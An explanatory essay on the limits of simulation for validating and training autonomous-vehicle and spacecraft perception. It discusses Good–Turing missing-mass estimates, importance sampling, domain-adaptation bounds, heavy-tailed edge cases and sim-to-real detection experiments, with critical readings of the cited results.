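Simulated miles are much cheaper. A thousand computers, each running a simulator at ten times real speed, would cover 275 million miles in about 46 days. Kalra and Paddock themselves list simulation among the methods that could supplement road tests. But a clean record in simulation limits the failure rate only for the simulator's own mix of events. Suppose that a share $u$ of real miles contains some condition that the simulator lacks, and that the car fails at a rate $f$ on those miles. Even if the simulator is perfect everywhere else, the most an engineer can claim is

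$$p_{real} \le \frac{3}{n} + u f$$

More simulation runs reduce only the first term. If the missing condition occurs on one mile in a million and causes a death one time in ten, it adds ten deaths per 100 million miles, about nine times the death rate for human drivers.

A contributor to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a thread on a system-safety mailing list, objects to Kalra and Paddock that nobody judges a car on mileage alone, and prefers to ask how much failure-free driving adds to the confidence that developers already had. That seems more realistic, and simulated tests are an obvious source of prior confidence. But the contributor concedes that strong claims remain hard to prove, because the final confidence depends heavily on the prior confidence. If the prior confidence came from a simulator, the problem of $uf$ remains.

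### Estimating what remains unseen

The share $u$ sounds impossible to estimate, since it concerns things nobody has recorded. Alan Turing and I. J. Good found a way to estimate something close to it while breaking German ciphers in the Second World War. *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (2024) defines the missing probability mass as the total probability of all types absent from a sample. If type $x$ has probability $p_x$ and appears $N_x$ times among $n$ events, the missing mass and its Good–Turing estimate are

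$$M_0 = \sum_{x:\,N_x = 0} p_x \;\approx\; \frac{f_1}{n}$$

where $f_1$ is the number of types that appear exactly once. For example, if a log of 10,000 events contains 40 types that appear once each, the next event will be of a new type with a probability of about 0.4%.

This works because each event in the log can be treated as new and compared with the other 9,999. The others lack its type only if that type appeared exactly once, which is true of 40 of the 10,000 events. So 0.4% of the events would have been new to someone who had seen all the others. On average, the estimate is slightly too high, by at most $1/n$, because it applies to a log with one event fewer.

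A fleet that logs 1,000 events a day could therefore expect about four events of new types a day at first. The estimate doesn't indicate what they will be or whether they are dangerous. It also depends on how finely engineers divide events into types. For example, the same log may contain 300 cases of "animal on the road" but only one of "kangaroo on the road".

Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, extended the idea to types with too few examples, using data from motion sensors worn by people. In one public dataset, the number of distinct states rose from 14 to 78 when they defined states by the sensor's tilt and the intensity of movement as well as the activity. The share of data in states with too few examples also rose. When they divided their own sensor data still more finely, about 95% of the probability lay in states with fewer than five examples. They found the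 same percentage in 275 hospital admissions sorted by diagnosis code, and concluded that such gaps are a general property of machine learning.

The match is weak evidence for that. They chose how finely to divide the sensor data, and 275 admissions spread over detailed diagnosis codes inevitably leave most codes with few patients. They also calculated the results from observed frequencies, which assign zero probability to anything unseen. The 95% therefore describes states that appear in the data but have few observations, and it was calculated without the Good–Turing estimate of entirely new states.

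The Good–Turing estimate requires independent samples from the world in which the machine will work. Real fleet logs come reasonably close if nobody filters them and the fleet doesn't move to a new city. Simulated samples don't, because the developer's program determines how often new types appear. If a simulator draws from a list of 500 event types, each type will probably have appeared many times after a million runs, so $f_1$ and the estimated missing mass are both zero. That estimate is correct for the next simulated event but doesn't apply to real ones. If a simulator instead gives every scene a random layout and counts each layout as a type, nearly every type appears only once and the estimate is close to 100%.

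### Importance sampling

Simulation is more useful for rare events that engineers already know about, because they can make such events common and correct for it afterwards. Let $P(x)$ be the real probability of a situation $x$, and $P(A \mid x)$ the probability that the system fails in it. The overall failure rate is

$$P(A) = \sum_x P(A \mid x)\,P(x) = \sum_x P(A \mid x)\,\frac{P(x)}{q(x)}\,q(x)$$

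Multiplying and dividing by $q(x)$ changes nothing, but the right-hand side is now an average over situations drawn from $q$, which the engineer can choose freely. The engineer therefore draws $n$ situations from $q$, runs the system in each, and calculates

$$\hat{P}(A) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}[\text{failure in run } i]\; \frac{P(x_i)}{q(x_i)}$$

Suppose a pedestrian steps out in thick fog on one trip in 100,000, and the car fails in 2% of those cases and never otherwise. The true rate is one failure in five million trips. An engineer who puts the foggy pedestrian into half of 10,000 simulated trips will see about 100 failures. Each has a weight of 0.00001/0.5 = 0.00002, so the estimate is 100 × 0.00002 / 10,000, or one in five million, which matches the true rate.

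The method has two conditions. First, the simulator must be able to produce every situation that can cause a real failure ($q(x) > 0$ wherever $P(A \mid x)P(x) > 0$). If it doesn't model a cracked propeller, then $q = 0$ for that fault, and no weighting can correct for the omission. Second, the engineer must know the real frequencies $P(x)$. If fog with pedestrians is ten times as common as the engineer believes, the estimate will be ten times too low, and further runs will make it more precise but no more accurate. Burton (2022) argues in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* that nobody can perfectly characterize the distribution of inputs for a system as complex as a self-driving car, so any measured failure rate is an approximation. The method also assumes that the system fails as often in simulated fog as in real fog.

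The main demonstration is *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, *Nature*, 2023). In its simulated traffic, the other vehicles mostly drive as recorded humans do, but at selected moments a neural network sets the probability that one nearby vehicle will make a dangerous move, such as cutting in. The program can then weight each crash by the ratio of the natural to the altered probabilities of all the moves that led to it. Most moments of driving contain no information about crashes, which made the network hard to train, so the team trained it only on the critical moments. In one experiment, this meant discarding 99.3% of the time steps.

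On a simulated two-lane highway, the network raised the crash rate from 0.000000158 to 0.00321 per 400-metre trip. After weighting, the estimated crash rate, crash types, speed differences at impact and near misses all matched those from ordinary simulated traffic. Estimating the crash rate to within 30% took about 91,000 trips instead of 190 million, a speed-up of about 2,100 times. For 25-kilometre trips, the speed-up was about 940 times.

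They then drove a real car among virtual traffic on two test tracks in Michigan, and reached the same precision after 156 tests on one track and 117 on the other. Ordinary testing would have taken more than 20 million on each, which is where the paper gets its headline speed-up of 100,000 times. However, the team used simpler traffic models for the track tests, because their detailed ones would still have required around 10,000 laps. A speed-up of about 1,000 to 2,000 times is a better guide to what the method achieves in realistic traffic.

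The team compared its results throughout with its own simulated traffic, built from large collections of real driving data. Feng and colleagues say that "unbiased" means having the same expected result as that traffic, so if the traffic contains too few drivers who cut in, the accelerated test will have the same error. On the tracks, the car's steering and braking were real, but it received the positions of the virtual vehicles by radio, so its cameras and lidar did not have to detect them. The experiments also varied only the vehicles and the shape of the road, not the weather. They are good evidence that the reweighting works and that it scales to long, complicated encounters, but they don't provide a failure rate for a perception component.

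For fault detectors, knowing how often each fault occurs is probably the harder condition to meet. Engineers can make a stuck sensor as common as they like in simulation, but to reweight the results they need its real rate in service. Without those rates, a guided search for dangerous faults can still find failures, but it can't show how often they will occur.

### The error of a model in a new domain

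Importance sampling is a way of testing a finished system. A developer who trains on simulated data also wants to know how much worse the model will do on real data. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a limit for problems with two possible answers, such as "healthy" and "faulty":

$$\varepsilon_T(h) \le \varepsilon_S(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\, d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}(D_S, D_T) + \lambda$$

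Here $h$ is the trained classifier, $\mathcal{H}$ is the set of classifiers that training could have produced, $S$ is the source of the training data (the simulator), and $T$ is the target (the real machine). The left-hand side is the error on real data.

The term $\varepsilon_S(h)$ is the error on simulated data, which the developer can measure on fresh simulated recordings with known labels.

The divergence $d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}$ measures how different the two kinds of recording look to classifiers in $\mathcal{H}$:

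$$d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}(D_S, D_T) = 2 \sup_{h,h' \in \mathcal{H}} \left| \Pr_{x \sim D_S}[h(x) \ne h'(x)] - \Pr_{x \sim D_T}[h(x) \ne h'(x)] \right|$$

The divergence is large if some pair of classifiers agrees on nearly all simulated recordings but often disagrees on real ones. It doesn't depend on labels, so the developer can estimate it from unlabelled data. Developers often approximate it by training another classifier to tell simulated recordings from real ones. The more errors that classifier makes, the smaller the estimated divergence.

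The last term is the combined error of the best single classifier for both domains:

$$\lambda = \min_{h \in \mathcal{H}} \left[ \varepsilon_S(h) + \varepsilon_T(h) \right]$$

If $\lambda$ is large, no classifier in the set does well on both kinds of data, and training on simulated data alone can't be expected to produce a good one.

The developer can't find $\lambda$ without labelled real faults, as an example shows. Suppose that half of all motors draw a high current and half a low one, both in the simulator and in reality. In the simulator, high current always means a worn bearing, and the detector learns this perfectly. The simulated error and the divergence are both zero. If high current also means a worn bearing in real motors, the detector is always right and $\lambda$ is 0. But the real motors with high current might instead be healthy and have cold grease, while the worn ones run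 loosely and draw less. The detector would then always be wrong, and $\lambda$ would be 1. The unlabelled recordings are identical in both cases, so someone has to open a few motors to find out which case applies.

*A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) notes that quantifying this term usually requires some labelled target data. Developers often assume that it is small. According to *KL Guided Domain Adaptation* (2021), it is zero if the same labelling rule is correct in both domains and belongs to $\mathcal{H}$. This condition is fairly plausible for camera images, since a pedestrian is a pedestrian in both domains, and people can check by labelling real photographs. It is much less safe to assume for faults, because the simulator may misrepresent the link between a fault and its signals.

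Domain adaptation doesn't remove the difficulty. Many such methods train a network until its internal features for simulated and real data are indistinguishable, which reduces the divergence. *Domain Adversarial Neural Networks for Domain Generalization* (2021) points out that this also changes $\lambda$. For example, a network could reduce the divergence by wrongly matching worn simulated motors with cold but healthy real ones.

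A few labelled real faults help. If training gives real data weight $\alpha$ and simulated data weight $1-\alpha$, Ben-David and colleagues show that the weighted error differs from the real error by at most $(1-\alpha)(\frac{1}{2}d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}} + \lambda)$. A high $\alpha$ reduces the effect of the simulator's inaccuracies, but training then depends mostly on very few real examples.

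Rare faults pose a further problem because $\varepsilon_T$ is an average over everything the machine records. If one recording in 10,000 contains a fault, a detector that never raises an alarm has an error of only 0.01%. The developer could apply the theorem to faulty recordings alone, so that the error becomes the miss rate. Then $\lambda$ is zero, since a detector that always raises an alarm misses nothing in either domain. But then even estimating the divergence requires real recordings that somebody has identified as faulty.

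In practice the bound is more useful as a list of what can go wrong than as a number. Estimating the divergence from $m'$ unlabelled recordings of each kind adds a term

$$4\sqrt{\frac{2d\log(2m') + \log(2/\delta)}{m'}}$$

where $\delta$ is the accepted chance of being wrong and $d$ is the VC dimension, a measure of how complicated the classifiers in $\mathcal{H}$ can be. With $d = 1{,}000$, which is tiny for a neural network, a million recordings of each kind and $\delta = 0.05$, this term alone is about 0.68. For larger networks it soon exceeds 1, and the bound then guarantees nothing.

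### New combinations or unmodelled causes

This mathematics does not settle whether a simulator could have produced the rare events that matter. The best argument that it could is that many rare events are new combinations of familiar things. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Philip Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University who is generally sceptical of achieving safety through testing, gives the example of a pedestrian resting a hand on the pole of a stop sign. A car should stop, let the pedestrian cross and drive on. If a construction worker is holding up the pole, the car should stay until the worker turns the sign round. A simulator that contains people, poles and signs can produce thousands of versions of both scenes, including many that no fleet has recorded.

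A similar argument applies to faults. A sensor can fail through corrosion, a loose plug or a manufacturing defect, but the controller receives only a signal that is stuck, drifting, noisy, late or missing. A simulator can combine those few patterns across all sensors without modelling the causes.

This argument works only if the list of elements is nearly complete and the simulator reproduces interactions between them, such as headlights reflecting off a wet road. The sampling must also reach the dangerous combinations among the enormous number of possible ones. Someone must have specified the right response, because the software won't treat the hand-held sign differently unless an engineer has realized that it matters. Training on the new combinations must then fix the problem, and Koopman warns that retraining sometimes doesn't.

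In *Software Risk and Autonomy*, Koopman (2018) imagines a car that meets an unsafe surprise once every million miles and a developer who tests it for a billion miles. The developer will see about 1,000 surprises. If there are 100 types, each occurring once in 100 million miles, every type will turn up about ten times and the developer can fix them all. If there are 100,000 types, each occurring once in 100 billion miles, the test will reveal only about 1% of them. Fixing those will lengthen the average distance between surprises from 1 million to just 1.01 million miles. Such a distribution has a heavy tail, meaning that many rare types together account for much of the risk. *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) concludes that repeatedly driving, failing and fixing may never make a car acceptably safe.

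Simulation would help with a heavy tail if it could generate the missing 99%, but Koopman objects that it "Only tests things you have thought of!" His team once found a perception system that had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training data lacked rain and construction zones. Developers could have added pedestrians in yellow to any simulator, but only if they had thought to do so.

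The heavy-tail argument also requires that the real tail be heavy, a claim the 2018 slides follow with a question mark, and that fixing one surprise do little to fix the others. If a detector that has learned to handle yellow raincoats also handles orange ones, 100,000 types of surprise may amount to a few hundred families. The objection about unmodelled causes matters only if those causes produce an appreciable share of real failures, so that $uf$ is large compared with the failure rate the developer wants to prove.

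Developers can test part of this with real logs. In Koopman's example with 100 types, almost none would appear exactly once among the 1,000 surprises, and the Good–Turing estimate would be close to zero. With 100,000 types, about 990 would appear once, and the estimate would be 99%. A developer could also apply the estimate twice to the same log, first counting whole situations as types and then counting their elements. Suppose 3,000 of 10,000 logged situations are unique, but only five elements appear in just one event each. About 30% of future events would then be new situations, but at most about one in 2,000 would contain an element missing from the log. This result would favour the argument from combinations, at least for events that the sensors recorded and engineers could describe.

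## Experiments that train perception on simulated data and test it on real data

Bounds from learning theory are usually too loose to predict how well a detector trained in simulation will work on real roads, so researchers measure its performance. They train copies of the same network on simulated, real or mixed data and test every copy on the same real images or lidar scans. In these experiments, simulated data usually helps most when real data is scarce, and sometimes it makes the detector worse. Many experiments report only an average, so it is harder to establish whether simulated data helps in rare conditions.

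### Scores and fair comparisons

An object detector draws a box around each object it finds. To decide whether a box is good enough, evaluators calculate its intersection over union (IoU) with the correct box:

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{\text{area that the two boxes share}}{\text{area that the two boxes cover together}}$$

If the correct box is 100 pixels wide and the detector draws one of the same size 20 pixels too far to the left, the IoU is 80/120, or 0.67. That counts as a detection if the threshold is 0.5 but not if it is 0.7. With $TP$ correct detections, $FP$ false alarms and $FN$ missed objects, the usual scores are

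$$P = \frac{TP}{TP+FP}, \qquad R = \frac{TP}{TP+FN}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Precision $P$ is the share of the detector's boxes that are correct, and recall $R$ is the share of actual objects it finds. The detector gives each box a confidence value. Accepting less confident boxes raises recall but usually lowers precision, so evaluators often plot precision against recall and report the area under the curve, called average precision. The mean of the average precision over all object classes is the mean average precision (mAP), and a perfect score is 1, or 100%.

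An improvement in a rare condition barely changes an overall average. In *A Concept for Requirements-Driven Identification and Mitigation of Dataset Gaps*, Moustafa, Bieshaar and colleagues write a model's expected loss as a sum over subgroups of the operating conditions, weighted by how often each occurs. If fog makes up 1% of the images and simulated fog cuts the loss there from 0.4 to 0.2, the total falls by only 0.002. Mean average precision (mAP), by contrast, gives a rare class with 20 objects in the test set the same weight as a common one with 20,000. With so few objects, though, the rare class's score and its contribution to the mean are very uncertain.

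### Early results from a video game

In *Driving in the Matrix*, Johnson-Roberson, Barto and colleagues (2016) captured training images from the video game Grand Theft Auto V. Their software could pause the game and save the same scene in several kinds of weather. It took rough boxes around the cars from the game's data and tightened them using each pixel's distance from the camera. The team trained three detectors on 10,000, 50,000 and 200,000 of these images respectively, and a fourth on 2,975 real street images from Cityscapes. They tested all four on finding cars in 7,481 real images from KITTI, where a detection counted as correct only if its box and the labelled box had an intersection over union (IoU) of at least 0.7.

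| Training data | Easy cars | Moderate | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 game images | 0.554 | 0.383 | 0.290 |
| 50,000 game images | 0.686 | 0.501 | 0.393 |
| 200,000 game images | 0.680 | 0.526 | 0.421 |
| 2,975 real images | 0.625 | 0.427 | 0.357 |

"Hard" cars are small in the image, difficult to see or cut off by its edge. The detectors trained on 50,000 and 200,000 game images beat the one trained on real images at every level of difficulty. This was striking at the time, but the real baseline was weak. Its training set had about a seventeenth as many images as the 50,000-image game set, and they came from a different camera and different streets than the test images. The team also derived the boxes for the real images from Cityscapes' coarse outlines, which is a handicap when a detection must reach an IoU of 0.7 to count. Real data was much more useful per image, since the detector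 trained on 2,975 real images did better than the one trained on 10,000 game images.

The game images included night, fog and rain. Johnson-Roberson and colleagues note that Cityscapes and KITTI were recorded in Germany at the same time of day with little variation in weather, so learning about darkness or fog could hardly improve a detector's test score.

Around the same time, robotics researchers began to use domain randomization. They vary the simulation's colours, textures, lighting and positions far beyond what is realistic, hoping that the real world will look like another variation. *Object Detection for Autonomous Driving in Chinese Rural Scenes* (Zhu, Lin and Wu, 2026) cites a later experiment that raised a detector's F1 score from 0.15 to above 0.8 by combining training images from the Unreal game engine with domain randomization. Like calibration, though, randomization can only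 vary what the simulator already contains.

Simulating the camera well can also help. Hagn (2024), in *Training and Validation of Visual Perception Functions for Autonomous Driving*, added lens artefacts and automatic exposure to synthetic street scenes and tuned them until the images resembled a real dataset. With these camera effects as the only change, a network trained on the synthetic images to assign a class to every pixel performed more than 7% better on real images.

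### Mixtures of real and simulated images

Most recent experiments add simulated images to real ones. *The Impact of Synthetic Data on Object Detection Model Performance* (2025), a study of pallet detection, found that training on up to 500 synthetic images alone did not match training on 160 real ones. Adding synthetic images helped most when only 10% of the real images were used, and still helped, but less, with more real data.

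Zhu and colleagues tested mixtures more systematically. They recorded about 85 kilometres of driving in a rural county in central China and labelled 14 classes of object, including electric tricycles and roadside stalls. Then they built similar villages in the Unreal Engine. They trained 13 detectors on each of three datasets and tested them on 517 real images. The means in this table are simple averages of their published scores at an IoU threshold of 0.5:

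| Training images | Mean mAP of 13 detectors | Best detector | Detectors that beat their real-only version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,200 real | 0.700 | 0.747 | – |
| 4,200 real and 2,100 simulated | 0.695 | 0.758 | 5 |
| 4,200 real and 4,200 simulated | 0.669 | 0.710 | 1 |

Zhu and colleagues conclude that a moderate amount of synthetic data improves detection. The best detector did improve, from 0.733 to 0.758, but seven of the 13 did worse with the smaller amount of synthetic data and one did not change. With only 517 test images, differences of 0.01 or 0.02 may be noise. The team also trained the real-only detectors on a laptop and the others on a server, so batch sizes may have differed. They argue that this did not affect the comparison, but batch size can change a network's accuracy.

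The drop with 4,200 simulated images is more consistent, affecting 12 of the 13 detectors. But it does not establish a general limit on the share of simulated data. Zhu and colleagues cite another experiment in which accuracy peaked with four synthetic images for every real one. The best ratio probably depends on how good the simulator is and how much real data the developer has.

The test set can also determine which mixture seems best. *How Real is CARLAs Dynamic Vision Sensor?* (2025) trained seven detectors on different mixtures of real event-camera recordings and simulated ones from CARLA. Event cameras record changes in brightness at each pixel instead of full frames. On a validation set that was 53% real and 47% simulated, balanced mixtures did best and a mostly real training set did much worse. On purely real test data, the score rose roughly in line with the real share of the training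 data, so a developer who relied on the mixed validation set would have chosen the wrong detector for real use.

### Driving clips from world models

Artists and engineers must build every object in a conventional simulator, but world models learn from recorded video. Examples of world models include NVIDIA's Cosmos, Waymo's World Model and Wayve's GAIA.

Ren, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Cosmos-Drive-Dreams*, explain how NVIDIA makes labelled training data with Cosmos. A program first draws the map and all vehicle positions from a real drive as an outline video, with lines for lanes and boxes for cars. A language model then rewrites the description of the drive, for example from a clear evening to thick fog. The video model starts with random noise and removes it step by step, guided by the outline and the new description, until a realistic clip remains. Another model can extend the front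 view to six cameras. Finally, an automatic check discards clips with visible errors, such as vanishing objects. It rejected 3% of the clips.

Because the traffic stays the same, the labels from the real drive should still be correct for the generated clip. One real drive can therefore become seven labelled clips with different weather or light.

Ren and colleagues acknowledge that generative models often produce rare events poorly because their training videos contain so few. They tried to reduce the problem by taking Cosmos, which had already been trained on tens of millions of general videos, and training it further on about 20,000 hours of driving selected for a balance of weather, light and traffic (Wayve used 14,000 hours for GAIA-2). Their examples include a street on fire and a moose crossing a snowy road. These show that the model can generate such scenes, but nobody measured whether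 a detector trained on the generated moose would recognize a real one.

Zeng, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Driving World Model as Synthetic Data Generator for Perception Tasks*, found a flaw in many earlier measurements. Experimenters had often trained a network on generated data and then on real data, which gave it twice as many epochs (passes through the training data) as the network trained on real data alone. Zeng and colleagues therefore doubled the real-only network's training too. The scores below are mean average precision (mAP) on nuScenes, a public set of real drives recorded with six cameras.

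| Training data | Standard training | Double training |
|---|---|---|
| 28,130 real samples | 34.5% | 38.4% |
| Real and MagicDrive | – | 35.4% |
| Real and DriveDreamer | – | 35.8% |
| Real and Panacea | – | 37.1% |
| Real and SubjectDrive | – | 38.1% |
| Real and 420 Dream4Drive samples | 36.1% | 38.7% |

All four earlier world models in the table made the detector slightly or considerably worse than the real-only network with the same amount of training. They seem to help when compared with 34.5%.

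The team's own system, Dream4Drive, inserts three-dimensional models of vehicles and other objects into real videos, then uses a world model to add suitable shadows and reflections. At higher image resolution, its 420 samples raised mAP by 4.6 percentage points with standard training and by 1.4 points with double or triple the training. Simply pasting the objects into the videos raised it by 4.0 points with standard training, 0.7 with double and 0 with triple. Realistic rendering therefore accounted for little of the gain with standard training but all of it with triple.

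### Distant vehicles, uncommon objects and bad weather

NVIDIA's *Bringing Far-Field Objects into Focus with Synthetic Data for Camera-Based AV Perception* reports one of the largest gains, in this case for distant vehicles. The company had more than a million real highway images, but most of the cars in them were less than 100 metres away, and lidar is too sparse to label cars reliably beyond about 200 metres. It added about 92,000 simulated images containing 371,000 cars up to 350 metres away. The F1 score on real test images improved by up to 33% for cars 190 to 200 metres away.

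This is a gain in the rare cases that the developers wanted to improve. However, NVIDIA does not give the scores before and after, so an improvement of 33% could mean a rise from 0.3 to 0.4 or from 0.6 to 0.8. The real test data also ended at 200 metres, so it cannot show whether the detector finds real cars at 300 metres, where simulated labels are most useful. Zeng and colleagues provide some independent support from a smaller experiment, in which inserting distant objects gave an mAP of 40.5%, compared with 39.7% for close ones. They suggest that close objects hide too much of the scene, while distant ones give the detector practice with difficult cases.

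Dream4Drive's gains at higher resolution came mostly from large vehicles such as buses, trucks and construction vehicles. Ren and colleagues found a similar pattern with lidar. Adding 150,000 generated lidar frames to 1,000 real clips raised average precision from 0.155 to 0.181 for buses and from 0.195 to 0.203 for trucks, but lowered it from 0.371 to 0.366 for cars. The mean over the three classes rose by 0.01, less than half the gain for buses.

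However, simulated examples do not guarantee good results for rare objects. In the Chinese villages, the best detectors scored about 0.88 for tricycles, but none exceeded 0.59 for market stalls or 0.47 for railings, even though the simulator contained both. Stalls vary greatly in shape, and crowds and goods often hide parts of them. Zhu and colleagues published scores for each class only for the 2:1 mixture of real and simulated images, so the effect of the simulated stalls is unknown.

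The evidence on weather is more detailed. Ren and colleagues trained a network on 2,000 real clips to find lane markings and tested it on 2,800 others, including some recorded in rain, in fog and at night. They compared Cosmos with simple image editing, which adds rain, fog or darkness to the pixels of real images. For both methods, the scores below are from training with as many altered or generated clips as real ones in each epoch.

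| Training data | F1, all clips | Rain | Fog | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real only | 0.532 | 0.458 | 0.524 | 0.547 |
| Real and edited images | 0.546 | 0.483 | 0.551 | 0.558 |
| Real and Cosmos clips | 0.566 | 0.506 | 0.572 | 0.581 |

Compared with real data alone, the Cosmos clips improved the score by 0.034 overall and by 0.048 in both rain and fog. But simple editing produced about half of the gain in rain and fog. Compared with editing, Cosmos added 0.020 overall and between 0.021 and 0.023 in each of the three difficult conditions. The comparison with editing is fairer because adding generated clips to every epoch probably gave the network more training than the real-only version had. It suggests that the world model improved lane detection in general, with no special effect in bad weather.

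Real data was more effective than either. For vehicle detection in fog, adding generated clips to 2,000 real ones raised average precision from 0.265 to 0.308, while using 20,000 real clips raised it to 0.418. This version of average precision tolerates some error in distance. Generated data also helped less as the amount of real data grew, improving lane detection in fog by 9.4% with 2,000 real clips and by 2.4% with 20,000.

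In another test, adding Cosmos data to 1,000 human-labelled clips improved vehicle detection about as much as collecting 9.3 times as many real clips. The traffic in the generated clips came from 52,000 other real drives, which software had labelled automatically, so some of the benefit may come from this extra real traffic rather than the new weather.

The clearest benefit for rare cases came from adding generated clips of those cases to the training set. Ren and colleagues trained a network that predicts the car's path directly from camera images. It had seen few sharp left turns or encounters with pedestrians and cyclists, so they added generated variants of such scenes, which made up at most 2% of the training set. On real recordings, the average error of the predicted path fell by 11% around pedestrians and cyclists and by 7% in left turns. On the general test set, the error barely changed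 (0.920 before and 0.923 after), so the general score alone would not have shown the improvement. But Ren and colleagues had already collected 1,000 real clips of these scenes, using 400 for the test sets and the rest for training, so the generated clips added variety to rare events they already had.

### Simulated corruptions and natural changes

Developers also test networks trained on real images by adding simulated fog, snow, noise or blur to ordinary photographs. They assume that a network that performs well on these altered images will also perform well under real changes. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested this assumption in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*. They evaluated 204 image-recognition networks under 213 conditions, including artificial corruptions and unedited photographs from new sources.

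They first had to separate robustness from general accuracy, because a better network usually does better on every test. From networks without special training for robustness, they calculated the accuracy $\beta$ that one would expect on the new photographs, given the network's accuracy on the standard test. A network's effective robustness is the amount by which it exceeds this expectation:

$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_2(f) - \beta(\text{acc}_1(f))$$

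Here $\text{acc}_1$ is the accuracy on the standard test and $\text{acc}_2$ is the accuracy on the new photographs. If networks with 80% accuracy on the standard test typically reach 70% on the new photographs, one that reaches 75% has an effective robustness of five percentage points.

Robustness to artificial corruptions was at best a weak predictor of robustness to natural changes, and most techniques that improved robustness to corruptions helped little with natural changes. More varied training data was the main exception. One network trained on a billion Instagram images gained 1.5 points of effective robustness, but another trained on 300 million images scored slightly below expectation, so quantity alone was not enough. The natural test sets covered changes such as different backgrounds and video frames, but not bad weather on roads.

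*Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues, 2025) compares the scores of networks trained on Cityscapes on artificially corrupted street scenes with their scores on ACDC, a set of real street images in fog, rain, snow and darkness.

| Artificial change | Real condition | Correlation of scores |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of 15 corruptions | All ACDC conditions | 0.759 |
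| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

Agnihotri and colleagues conclude from the first row that artificial corruptions are a reliable substitute on average. Unlike Taori and colleagues, they correlated raw scores without subtracting the part that general accuracy explains, so some of the correlation may arise because good networks do well on both tests. Their results for individual conditions are a stronger reason for caution. Scores in artificial fog account for only about 12% of the variation in real-fog scores, and scores with an overlay of frost predict real-fog scores better.

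*Is Synthetic Data all We Need?* (2024) suggests that training data without natural imperfections can make a network fragile. Artificial snow reduced the accuracy of a network trained on real photographs from 80% to 44%, and that of the same type of network trained on generated images from 43% to 7%. According to the paper, real photographs already contain noise and blur, while generated images mostly do not. *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (2025) found that pretraining a standard network raised its average score from 60% to 83% on datasets with controlled changes, but only from 53% to 68% on real-world datasets. Pretraining helped in both cases, so tests on controlled changes can correctly show that a method helps but overstate how much.

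### Spacecraft and the lack of real training images

A spacecraft that refuels a satellite or removes debris has to estimate the target's pose (its position and orientation) from camera images. Developers have almost no real images to train on, because they can't send a camera into orbit just to collect data. This makes spacecraft pose estimation a good test of training on simulated data alone.

SPEED+, a dataset from Stanford University, has close to 60,000 synthetic images of a satellite called Tango. Its two main test sets are photographs of a half-size model in a laboratory. One has 6,740 images taken in diffuse light, like sunlight reflected from the Earth, and the other has 2,791 taken under a bright lamp that imitates direct sunlight. Researchers call these hardware-in-the-loop images, but the hardware is a camera and a model satellite, not a vehicle controller. According to *Domain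 Generalization for In-Orbit 6D Pose Estimation* (2024), the laboratory images differ from the synthetic ones mainly in lighting and surface texture, and direct light is harder than diffuse light because it overexposes parts of the image.

Park and D'Amico (2022), in *Robust multi-task learning and online refinement for spacecraft pose estimation*, used the standard score for this task, which adds two errors:

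$$E = \arccos\frac{\text{tr}(\tilde{R}^{\top} R) - 1}{2} + \frac{\lVert \tilde{t} - t \rVert}{\lVert t \rVert}$$

The first term is the angle in radians between the estimated orientation $\tilde{R}$ and the true orientation $R$. The second is the position error divided by the true distance. For example, at a distance of 10 metres, an orientation error of 8° and a position error of 20 centimetres give a score of 0.14 + 0.02 = 0.16.

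The network was first trained only on synthetic images of the satellite, with random changes to brightness, noise, blur and texture and with artificial sun flares. It then adapted to 4,096 unlabeled laboratory images. This step adjusted only a small part of the network, to increase its confidence about which pixels belonged to the satellite.

| Laboratory light | After synthetic training | After adaptation |
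|---|---|---|
| Diffuse | 22 cm, 8.0° | 16 cm, 5.6° |
| Direct | 23 cm, 10.4° | 16 cm, 9.8° |

Synthetic training therefore transferred fairly well to photographs of a physical object. Adaptation reduced the orientation error by 30% in diffuse light but only by about 6% in direct light, where the network was worse. Adaptation used the test images without their labels. A spacecraft could do the same with its own images, but only after it had taken enough of them, which might be too late for its first approach.

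The method that works best under one kind of light may not work best under another. *Spacecraft Pose Estimation Based on Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2022) includes results from a 2021 international competition on SPEED+, in which different teams won on the two test sets, which differ in lighting. Park and D'Amico warn that good results in the laboratory may not be matched in space, since the laboratory images also differ from real ones. Without a large set of labelled images from orbit, nobody can measure that remaining difference or compare simulated training with real training.

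### Rare events in the test data

The supply of real test images limits all these experiments, because an event too rare to provide enough training data is usually also too rare to provide enough test data. Suppose training on simulated fog reduces a detector's miss rate for pedestrians in real fog from 30% to 20%. To have an 80% chance of confirming this at the 5% significance level, an experimenter needs about 290 pedestrians in fog for each version of the detector, or somewhat fewer if both are tested on the same ones. If one pedestrian in a hundred is in fog, that takes a test set with around 29,000 pedestrians.

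Test sets may also exclude the hardest cases. *Event-RGB Fusion for Spacecraft Pose Estimation Under Harsh Lighting* (2025) points out that the makers of SPEED+ removed images with severe overexposure and glare. A network that fails in such lighting could therefore still score well. In nuScenes, most vehicles are to the left of the recording car. Zeng and colleagues found that inserting objects on the left improved their detector's score more than inserting them on the right. They suspect this was because the validation data had few difficult cases on the right. The simulated examples on the right may have been just as useful on the road, even though they raised the score less.

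Experimenters can deliberately collect real examples of rare cases, such as the fog and snow scenes in the ACDC dataset, or stage some of them on a test track. This works for conditions that somebody has thought of and can find or reproduce. But once developers have hundreds of real examples, they can also train on some of them, so simulation is no longer the only source of training data for that condition.

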